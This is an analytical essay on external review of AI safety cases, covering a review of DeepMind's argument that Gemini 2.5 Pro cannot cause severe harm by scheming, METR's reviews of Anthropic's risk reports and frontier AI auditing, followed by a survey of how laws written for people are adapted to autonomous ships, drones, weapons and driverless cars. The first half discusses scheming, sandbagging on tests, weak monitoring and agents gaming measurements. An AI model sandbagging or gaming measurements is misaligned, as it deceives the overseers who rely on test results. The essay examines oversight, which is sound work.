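Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed this argument using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. The reviewers worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft of the paper.

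The reviewers began by studying the method, because some of them had never worked on a safety case. Each then read DeepMind's argument alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Next they examined what decision the case was meant to support, what its terms meant and whether each step followed from the one before. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work.

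The team also built its own model of the system, brainstormed ways the system could do severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Some of these needed no scheming, because an unreliable AI model in an important enough place could do severe damage by mistake. Members then looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premises, read the sources it cited and weighed its test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which criticized the reliance on test results, the reliance on human oversight and the absence of any evidence about how the company managed safety.

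#### What they found

Some of the problems were basic. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might have in use. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Deployment across Google would put the model near Search and Android and call for much stronger evidence.

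A deeper problem was that DeepMind gave little support for one premise. It reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. DeepMind described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees.

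The reviewers did find counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release caused Knight Capital, a trading firm, to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Neither change had to be skillfully hidden to cause this damage. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often a saboteur would succeed, but one disastrous change that passed ordinary checks is enough to weaken a premise that this cannot happen.

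The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims, using words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities in DeepMind's tests. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that the model would lack those abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

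It was also unclear how long the case would remain valid. DeepMind expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. But the case relied on the model lacking planning, creativity and awareness of its own situation. These abilities make a model more useful, so DeepMind had commercial reasons to develop them.

#### What they recommend, and how far to trust it

Barrett and colleagues want developers to give reviewers the purpose of the safety case, exact definitions, a model of the system and its surroundings, a hazard analysis, and the conditions under which the case expires. Reviewers should judge the dangers and the weakest points for themselves before they read the developer's view. If developers have to keep some evidence secret, they should disclose that it exists, explain its role, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. With closer contact with the developer,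 the review team could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing, instead of spending weeks filling the gaps itself.

The complaints about definitions and the unsupported premise look sound, and anyone can check them against DeepMind's text. The evidence for the review method is thinner. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, and nobody gave the same safety case to a second team that didn't use the method. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, before most of the structured work began. The two who weighed the test results valued the exercise but did not find its output directly useful. The team also held the safety case to the standard for a release decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could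 examine.

One round of comments took four person-months, which would be about three weeks for six people working full time. A developer's reply and a second round would add to that, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster cycle is possible for companies in a hurry to release.

### Would another team agree?

Barrett and colleagues do not measure how much the six reviewers agreed, but they report that the more experienced reviewers spotted more on first reading. The early list of doubts covered most of the later findings only when it combined everyone's notes, so a single reviewer would probably have missed a good deal.

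Separate teams are rarely compared on the same safety case, so the best numbers come from academic peer review. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's rate of a little under a quarter, would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. Safety reviewers may well agree more often, because they answer a narrower question than whether a paper is good enough and don't have to fill a fixed number of places. Still, an authority that relies on one panel should want to know whether a second would have reached the same decision.

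Comparing two reviews also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a safety case and another finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four. If they had only two flaws in common, the same calculation would give a total of about 60, of which they would have found 20. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams find the obvious ones, so the true number of missed flaws is larger than the estimate.

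### Language models as reviewers

A language model is attractive as an extra reviewer because a second or third human team is expensive. It can read a long safety case in minutes, check whether a term changes meaning between chapters and compare every claim with its cited source. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues asked language models to suggest defeaters, or doubts, about the safety arguments for two systems. The models produced some that experts already knew and some plausible new ones. Newer models should do better.

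Someone must still decide which of the suggested doubts are serious, and that is harder than suggesting them. If a model lists 100 doubts and only five matter, an expert can spend days sorting through them.

Several runs of one model are also less useful as reviewers than several people. If three independent reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 6.4 per cent. If three runs of a model each have the same 60 per cent chance but share the same blind spots, the chance that all three miss it can be as high as 40 per cent.

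Independence is a bigger problem when the system under review is a language model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the company's misalignment assessment. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Claude may catch logical errors in that assessment as well as a person would. But if Claude models had a hidden bias, a review by Claude would be among the least reliable ways to find it. A model from another company would be a better reviewer, though it might have learned from much of the same text.

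### Outside review of the most capable models

Most general-purpose AI models can be released without the kind of official approval that the FAA gives aircraft, so outside review depends largely on what developers allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most outside assessments of the leading companies used only public information and products. According to the paper, developers who gave deeper access usually did so under individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

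Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits with four levels of assurance. They consider the first level the peak of existing practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level now for every frontier developer and the second soon for the most advanced.

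To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors, as one does for accountants in the United States, and findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could be hired to do these audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. Their basic comparison is still fair, since company accounts get more rigorous outside scrutiny than most frontier AI systems do.

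#### METR and Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an example of what a good reviewer can conclude from limited access. The reviewers work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages, and Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

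The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

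A reviewer can hold both views at once, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that 80 per cent of misaligned models and 99 per cent of sound ones would pass the company's tests. After a pass, the chance of misalignment is still about 4 per cent. If a misaligned model of today's ability had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about one in 2,500, but the rating of "low" would depend on the model's weakness. If a later model passed the same tests but had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, the overall risk would be about one in 50.

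A review based on a company's documents also misses whatever the company has failed to notice. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months. During that time, an outsider who read only the company's account of its safeguards could hardly have known about the gap.

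Anthropic has since started to give a METR team wider access, like that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

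Better access led to a more pointed finding on another subject, the automation of AI research. METR saw extensive confidential data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

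Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe how far they depended on redacted material. But the public now has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools might one day analyse such material and release only a summary, but the public would then have to trust the tool.

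Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit.

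METR's record suggests that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new access, and Anthropic's decision to give up the veto meets part of the complaint about authority. The rest of the complaint stands, because METR can publish a finding that a risk report is inadequate but cannot delay a release. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse to authorise a medical device, and a European authority can refuse to approve a car.

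## Where do rules written for people break down?

An authority that can refuse a system still needs rules to judge it by, and legislators wrote many of those rules for people. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) says early debate on the subject focused on the "substitution effect", the question of what the law should do when a machine takes a person's place. Regulators have since concentrated on managing the risks of AI, which leaves much of the older law unchanged.

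The 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea require every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". A cargo ship with nobody aboard relies on cameras and microphones instead. There are four main ways to fix this mismatch. A court or regulator can adopt a functional reading, interpreting "sight" by its purpose so that a camera linked to recognition software counts. A government can exempt the ship, usually on conditions. Legislators can amend the rule, perhaps by specifying how far away the ship must detect a small boat. They can also shift the duty to the company that runs the ship and let it decide how to keep watch.

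Which repair is suitable depends on what the rule assumes about the person.

### Six assumptions about people

Some rules require a legal status that only a person can hold. US patent law requires an inventor to be an "individual", and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that this means a human being. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor in two patent applications. DABUS could not qualify, however inventive it was, because it lacked that status. The decision rules out a functional reading of "individual", so Congress would have to amend the statute before an AI system could count as an inventor. A functional reading can work for other words, such as "driver", which NHTSA read that way in its 2016 letter to Google.

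Other rules assume that the decision-maker has a human body. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that under the FAA's Part 107 rules, the pilot of a small commercial drone, or a network of observers, must keep it in uninterrupted view. They must do so without any device except corrective lenses, so a camera can't plausibly count. Companies that want to fly farther have to apply for individual waivers. Rules like this are often the easiest to fix permanently, because legislators can work out the purpose of the eyesight requirement and set a standard for sensors that meets it.

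Most serious crimes require a mental state such as intent, and Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that such concepts do not necessarily suit AI systems. California and New York have tried to avoid this problem in their laws on the most advanced AI models, which cover the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws place duties on the developer, so no court has to find the model guilty. But murder depends on a state of mind, so anyone who applies the definition must still decide what the imaginary human was thinking.

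The collision rules also expect sailors to take the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". Sailors know roughly what this means because they have similar eyes, training and limits. An autonomous ship may track fifty vessels at once, which no sailor could do, but fail to understand that a man slowly raising and lowering his arms in a dinghy is asking for help. Ordinary human ability is too low a standard for the first task and too high for the second. A functional reading doesn't help much, since nobody knows which mistakes are ordinary for a machine. Amending the rule to list the tasks and set a level of performance for each would be better, though the dispute over the "competent and careful" driver shows how hard it is to agree on the level.

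Aviation law often depends on a person who can give reasons and answer charges. In an emergency, an American pilot may break flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but the FAA can then demand a written report. Before suspending a pilot's certificate, the agency must normally tell the pilot the charges and allow a response. An automated aircraft can supply a log of its speed, position and sensor readings. A language model could turn that log into a fluent report, but the report might not describe what caused the decision. The practical fix is to require detailed records and hold the operating company responsible for them.

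Finally, many rules work by threatening punishment. The FAA forbids careless or reckless flying, and a pilot suspended for 30 days may come back more careful. The same suspension would not change an automated flying program. The agency could achieve more by penalising the company, which can change the software.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) doubts that sanctions aimed at AI agents themselves, such as disabling them or confiscating their assets, would work well. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and an agent's motivations may differ so much from a human's that threats do not deter it. One alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system judge their own conduct by the law, whether or not anyone will punish them. An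 AI agent with a similar disposition would need fewer threats. But Kolt warns that it would be difficult to confirm that an agent had this disposition, because agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement and defeat its purpose.

### Ships without crews

Shipping law makes several of these assumptions together because its treaties presuppose a crew on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In May 2026, the IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, known as the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

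The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions. Software may therefore plan a voyage, monitor the surroundings and steer the ship away from danger, but it may not be the master. A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, in every mode of operation, and should have the means to intervene. The master may be in a control centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time.

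The drafters thus defined the work by function but still required a human to be responsible for it. After a collision, investigators will have a person to question, and prosecutors may have one to charge. But the master may not have been able to prevent the collision, depending on how much warning she had and how many other ships she was watching.

The Code leaves the collision rules in force, including the requirement to keep a look-out by sight and hearing. It allows remote operators to keep watch from land, which implies that a person can "see" through a camera. It is less clear whether software can keep a proper look-out with no person watching. Under the Code, a navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", but a voluntary code cannot change the meaning of a separate treaty, and a court could still find that the ship had no proper look-out. The collision rule requires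 "all available means" "as well as" sight and hearing, and the natural reading is that radar adds to a sailor's senses without replacing them.

A master's duty to help people in distress shows the limits of interpretation even more plainly. Reinterpreting the word "assist" does not help a person in the water if there is no crew to throw a line. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should therefore have its own rescue plan, equipment that is safe to use without a crew, somewhere for survivors to stay, and a way for them to talk to the control centre.

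The Code addresses the need for reasons by calling for records. The ship should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions where relevant, and investigators should get the data on request. Investigators can establish from such records that the software classified a fishing boat as a wave, but they may not learn why.

Ships can still receive exemptions. The Code applies to a ship when the country that registers it considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient, and the ship's safety certificates should record any resulting exemption. A port inspector can then see which usual requirements the ship does not meet.

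### Drones without pilots

Aviation law concentrates responsibility in one person. Under American rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. Part 107 requires each small drone to have a remote pilot in command. This is awkward for a company with 200 delivery drones that mostly fly themselves, because it would need many pilots who each had little to do.

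In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, says it would replace a patchwork of waivers with a performance-based framework. The proposal would not allow drones to carry passengers. It would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 under Part 107, according to a comparison by AirData, which sells drone software.

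The same comparison lists individual pilots as the users of Part 107 and organisations as the users of Part 108. Under the proposal, a company would appoint an operations supervisor to oversee all its flying and flight coordinators to oversee particular flights. The main change is therefore to shift the duty to a company. That makes sense for a fault in shared software, which a company can correct across its fleet and a single pilot cannot. But a pilot in command also has the authority to refuse a flight her employer wants, for instance because a storm is coming. If responsibility moves to the company, somebody inside it needs a similar power.

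The most contested part of the proposal is which aircraft must give way, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft, and pilots of crewed aircraft must watch for one another. The proposal would generally give a drone priority over a crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting its position, so the rule would rely on radio rather than sight. The pilot of an old crop-duster would have to carry a transmitter or give way to drones. Adapting the law to a machine can therefore create duties for people who never use one.

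President Trump ordered the FAA to finish the rule by 1 February 2026, but the agency missed the deadline. It sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), and the review was still under way on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the government publishes the text, outsiders can't be sure that it still contains these provisions.

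### Weapons and human judgement

The law of war also places its duties on people. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined this treaty, but according to its Defense Department's manual on the law of war, the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and a weapon cannot have an obligation.

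The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles over an area for 30 minutes and attacks any air-defence radar it detects. At launch, the nearest civilians are several kilometres away. Twenty minutes later, a bus full of refugees stops beside a radar. The commander's judgement was sound at launch, but it no longer fits the facts, and the weapon cannot make a new one.

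The commander can allow for this by limiting where and for how long the weapon may search. Thirty minutes may be reasonable over open sea but far too long near a town. These limits are operating conditions like those of a self-driving car, and testers can check whether the weapon stays within them. They cannot test in the same way whether harm would be "excessive", because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The fix for weapons is therefore nearly the opposite of the one proposed for drones. The duty stays with individual people, and the machine must be restricted enough for them to fulfil it.

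Governments have discussed international rules on such weapons for more than ten years. A draft text in the Geneva talks, quoted by ThePrint, calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments to use a conference that November to open negotiations on a new protocol.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result, a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The 128 member states must decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the outcome.

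### Rules that relied on human limits

In all these cases, a rule fits a machine badly because the machine lacks something. Some rules apply to machines without difficulty but now protect people less, because the slowness and cost of human work once limited the harm.

American police have long been allowed to follow a suspect's car on public roads without a warrant. Following a car day and night for four weeks, with four officers at a time, takes 2,688 hours of police work, so the police rarely did it. A satellite tracker does the same job cheaply. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), about a man whose car the police had tracked for 28 days, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The Supreme Court ruled against the police, but the majority based its decision on the police having physically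 attached a device to the car. That reasoning would not cover a network of cameras that recognises number plates.

Penalties can also depend on human limits. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one offence in 1,000. A commuter who drives slightly too fast on 500 journeys a year can expect to pay about $100. If an AI system detects every offence, she owes $100,000 under the same law. Kolt fears that such "perfect enforcement" would suppress civil disobedience. People who want to challenge an unjust law might also face penalties before a court could hear them.

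Limits on human expertise have also protected the public. Financial rules with many loopholes may have worked tolerably well only because clever lawyers are expensive. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI system given the world's financial information and laws and told to maximize legal profit. Schneier expects it to find many new loopholes, including some that people would never notice. A reviewer who tested this system for compliance with the law would have to pass it.

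The four repairs do not fit this problem well. A functional reading or an exemption does not help when the rule already applies. Amendment can help, but legislators have to set a limit that nobody previously needed to state, such as a maximum period of tracking without a warrant, or a lower fine for minor speeding. They may also be slow to notice the need. A drone company that cannot fly under the existing rules will apply for a waiver and lobby for a new rule, but a company or agency that benefits from an outdated rule has no reason to complain, and the people the rule affects may not know what has changed.

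### Are AI systems like corporations?

These difficulties may be temporary, because the law has adapted to new kinds of actors before. A corporation has no body or mind, yet it can own property, make contracts and commit crimes. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for paying illegal rebates, and attributed to the company the knowledge and purposes of the employees who had arranged them. Perhaps courts can find intent in a program too.

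The usual reply is that corporations act through people. An airline's pilot holds the certificate and looks out of the window, and its managers form intentions, give evidence in court and occasionally go to prison. The law can treat the airline as a person because it can attribute these people's observations, reasons and guilt to the airline. When software steers a ship around a fishing boat, there may be no employee who saw the boat or decided which way to turn.

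This reply is stronger for some of the six assumptions than for others. Legislators created the legal status of corporations and could create one for AI systems, which currently have none, as Kolt and colleagues note. Sensors can replace much of what eyes and ears do. But when a corporation has intentions, explains itself or suffers a punishment, people do most of what matters legally, and a program running by itself has no equivalent. Legal status could even make matters worse. If an AI system were the only party responsible for an accident and owned nothing, the injured person would have nobody worth suing, unless the law also required insurance.

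The history of corporations supports a more modest version of the objection. The law did adapt to them, but it took generations and needed new rules on registration, accounts and directors' duties, because an analogy with existing persons was not enough. For AI systems, the quickest solution is often to hold the corporation behind the machine responsible, because it has assets, a licence it could lose and managers who can answer questions. This works best if one company both understood the danger and could have prevented it. Where a developer and an operator each hold part of that knowledge, as with the renewal program, each may sincerely argue that the other was better placed to prevent the accident.

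## How is traffic law being changed for cars without drivers?

Federal vehicle rules in the United States define a driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how that definition applied to a car it was developing with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had left them out because it feared passengers would use them to override the computer. NHTSA (2016) answered in February that nobody inside such a car could be its driver, so it made more sense to apply the word to "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", which in Google's car was the self-driving system.

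This functional reading settled little, because an American manufacturer must certify that each car meets every federal safety standard, and calling the computer the driver does not show that the car meets any of them.

### What NHTSA told Google

NHTSA could apply a few rules through interpretation alone. When a brake light is mounted inside the car, one standard requires carmakers to minimise any reflections from it that the driver might see in the rear window. NHTSA thought Google might be able to certify that its car met this standard, since a design could keep reflections out of the system's "eyes". Another standard requires a label with tyre information on the driver's side of the car. NHTSA let Google put the label on the left, where it customarily goes.

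More often, NHTSA accepted that the computer was the driver but had no way to check compliance. Warning lights, for example, must be "visible to" the driver. Google's computer would learn of a brake fault from an electronic signal, and NHTSA had no test for whether a signal is visible to a computer. The rules on mirrors and reversing cameras posed the same problem, because their test procedure refers to the position of the driver's eyes. Google suggested that its sensors should satisfy these rules if they gave the system at least as good a view. NHTSA replied that it would first need criteria and tests for comparing the views. It enforces its standards by testing cars, so it declined to treat Google's car as compliant with rules it could not test.

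Some rules left no room for interpretation. The brake standard requires that the main brakes "be activated by means of a foot control". Google argued that its computer could stop the car as well as the standard required. NHTSA agreed to treat the computer as the driver here too, but noted that it has no foot to operate the control. An agency cannot use an interpretation to contradict plain text, so NHTSA would have to amend the standard. In the meantime, Google could apply for an exemption.

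NHTSA did not propose that amendment until June 2026, more than ten years later. The table compares NHTSA's answers to Google with the position at the end of July 2026, as described in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) and its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

| Rule | Answer to Google in 2016 | Position at the end of July 2026 |
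|---|---|---|
| Tyre label on the "driver's side" | The left side will do | NHTSA proposed an amendment in April |
| Gear display "in view of the driver" | The computer is the driver, but no test exists | NHTSA proposed an exception in March |
| Warning lights "visible to" the driver | The computer is the driver, but no test exists | NHTSA plans an amendment |
| Mirrors and reversing camera | The computer is the driver, but no test exists | NHTSA plans an amendment |
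| Wipers, for the view from the driver's seat | A computer has no seat, so Google cannot certify | NHTSA proposed an exception in March |
| Headlamp switch for the driver's "hand or foot" | The wording rules it out | NHTSA plans an amendment |
| Brakes with "a foot control" | The wording rules it out | NHTSA proposed an amendment in June |

None of the proposals was final at that point. The table covers only part of the task, since NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 federal standards apply to new vehicle designs.

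### From brake pedal to electronic command

Some of these rules lose their purpose when nobody drives. Carmakers have to display the selected gear so that a driver does not pick the wrong one and reverse into a wall. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposes to drop the display for cars without "manually operated driving controls", a term the agency defined in 2022 for controls such as a steering wheel and pedals. The computer in these cars chooses the gear and keeps a record of it, so no passenger can choose the wrong one. A self-driving car with a steering wheel must keep the display, because a person might drive it. NHTSA took comments on the proposal until 15 April.

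In 2016, NHTSA treated this as a question about what was in the computer's field of view. It now asks what the display is for, which is much easier to answer.

NHTSA wants to keep the performance requirement in its brake standard but change how a car may meet it, because the standard's purpose still matters without a driver. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that only cars with manual driving controls would need a brake pedal. In other cars, onboard systems would have to apply the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on commands from outside the vehicle. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers may need it to decide whether to use the car. The parking brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20 per cent slope.

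The required stopping distances would not change, but testers would start measuring them at a different moment. Testers now measure from when someone applies force to the brake pedal. For a car without a brake pedal, they would measure from when the driving system sends the electronic command to brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent, which is correct for brake testing.

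In both cases, though, the measurement starts after the decision to brake. Suppose two driverless cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and each can stop within 20 metres of the command to brake, so both get the same result in the brake test. A child steps into the road 35 metres ahead. If the computer sends the command after half a second, the car stops 8 metres short of her. If it takes two seconds, the car hits her at about 40 kilometres per hour.

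NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not cover whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The old standard did not cover that either, but it didn't need to, because a state had tested the person who would press the pedal. A car without a pedal has no such driver, and no federal driving test has yet replaced the state test.

#### What else the pedal was for

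The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing and law enforcement officials, objected to the proposal in August. AAMVA (2026) argued that police and firefighters need manual controls to handle a car in an emergency, especially when the car has stopped working. It also criticised NHTSA for taking no position on how a passenger should tell the car to stop. The association wants NHTSA to settle these details before letting manufacturers remove the controls.

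Equipment for drivers often serves a second purpose that the rule doesn't mention. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) gives the example of door mirrors, which also help people in a parked car see whether it is safe to get out. The association has found a similar second use for the brake pedal. But the pedal isn't necessarily the best solution, since a passenger could press it by accident in moving traffic. A release control that only emergency crews can reach, plus a stop button that asks the car to pull over safely, might serve both purposes better. NHTSA would have to require them, but so far it proposes to deal with passenger controls through its powers over defects, and later through standards for driving performance.

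The existing test for reversing cameras places cylinders behind the car and requires the driver's screen to show them. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA plans to require that a driverless car detect the cylinders. This approach is promising because a tester can check detection without deciding what "visible" means for a computer. The test would still not show whether the car stops for a cylinder it has detected.

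### Exemptions in the meantime

Companies can apply for exemptions instead of waiting for the amendments. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years. The vehicles have no steering wheel, and the exemption covers eight federal standards, including the one on brakes (Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

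NHTSA has also changed how it supervises exempted vehicles. It used to set conditions only rarely, and when it did, a single set applied for the vehicle's whole life. It can now issue a first authorisation that fits what the driving system can currently do, perhaps at low speed in a small area, and widen or tighten it later. This lets NHTSA limit exposure while there is still little evidence. Some states license teenagers in a similar way, allowing them to drive only by day at first and giving them more freedom as they gain experience.

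However, only cars with unusual designs, such as those without a brake pedal, need an exemption. According to the 2019 notice, existing federal standards contain nothing about a car's ability to drive itself and don't prohibit a manufacturer from fitting a driving system. A company that adds one to a car with a steering wheel, pedals and ordinary seats can therefore certify it like any other car, even if the system drives badly.

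### A federal test of driving

In January 2025, NHTSA tried to close part of this gap by proposing a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). Companies would have submitted to independent assessment and reported vehicle data, some of which NHTSA would have published. In return, they could have received exemptions from federal standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, the same day it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement.

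Its main reason was that few companies would have joined. Crowell & Moring quote the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body for carmakers, which warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. That is believable, because an exemption is of little use to a company whose cars have steering wheels. But the companies that most need checking are the least likely to join a voluntary programme, so low participation is also an argument for compulsory review, which the National Safety Council, a safety charity, had asked for.

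In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it had started work on performance standards for how driverless cars drive. According to Sidley, the agency wants metrics that predict and track safety outcomes, and a test for each driving competency. It had not yet proposed a rule, and Sidley doubts that NHTSA will finish the standards under the current administration. The funding schedule supports that doubt, because NHTSA is paying for a $5 million project in which experts will gather data for the standards over three years, into 2029.

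#### Objective tests and safety cases

The United States requires vehicle standards to be objective, which makes this harder there than elsewhere. The requirement also rules out a safety case as a federal standard, because reviewers judge safety cases by opinion as well as measurement.

In June 2026 the United States nevertheless voted for the new UN rules, which depend heavily on safety cases. A month later NHTSA repeated that any American standard for driving must be stated in objective terms. The United States can hold both positions because the UN rules let each country decide how much of them to adopt.

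NHTSA could combine the two methods, for example by writing a range of values into each test. If the standard allows an inspector to choose any speed from 20 to 60 kilometres per hour and any distance from a list, the manufacturer can't tune the car for a single run. Results would still be repeatable, because a second inspector could choose the same values. This would set a firm minimum for the situations in the standard, but would provide little evidence of how the car handles the many situations outside it.

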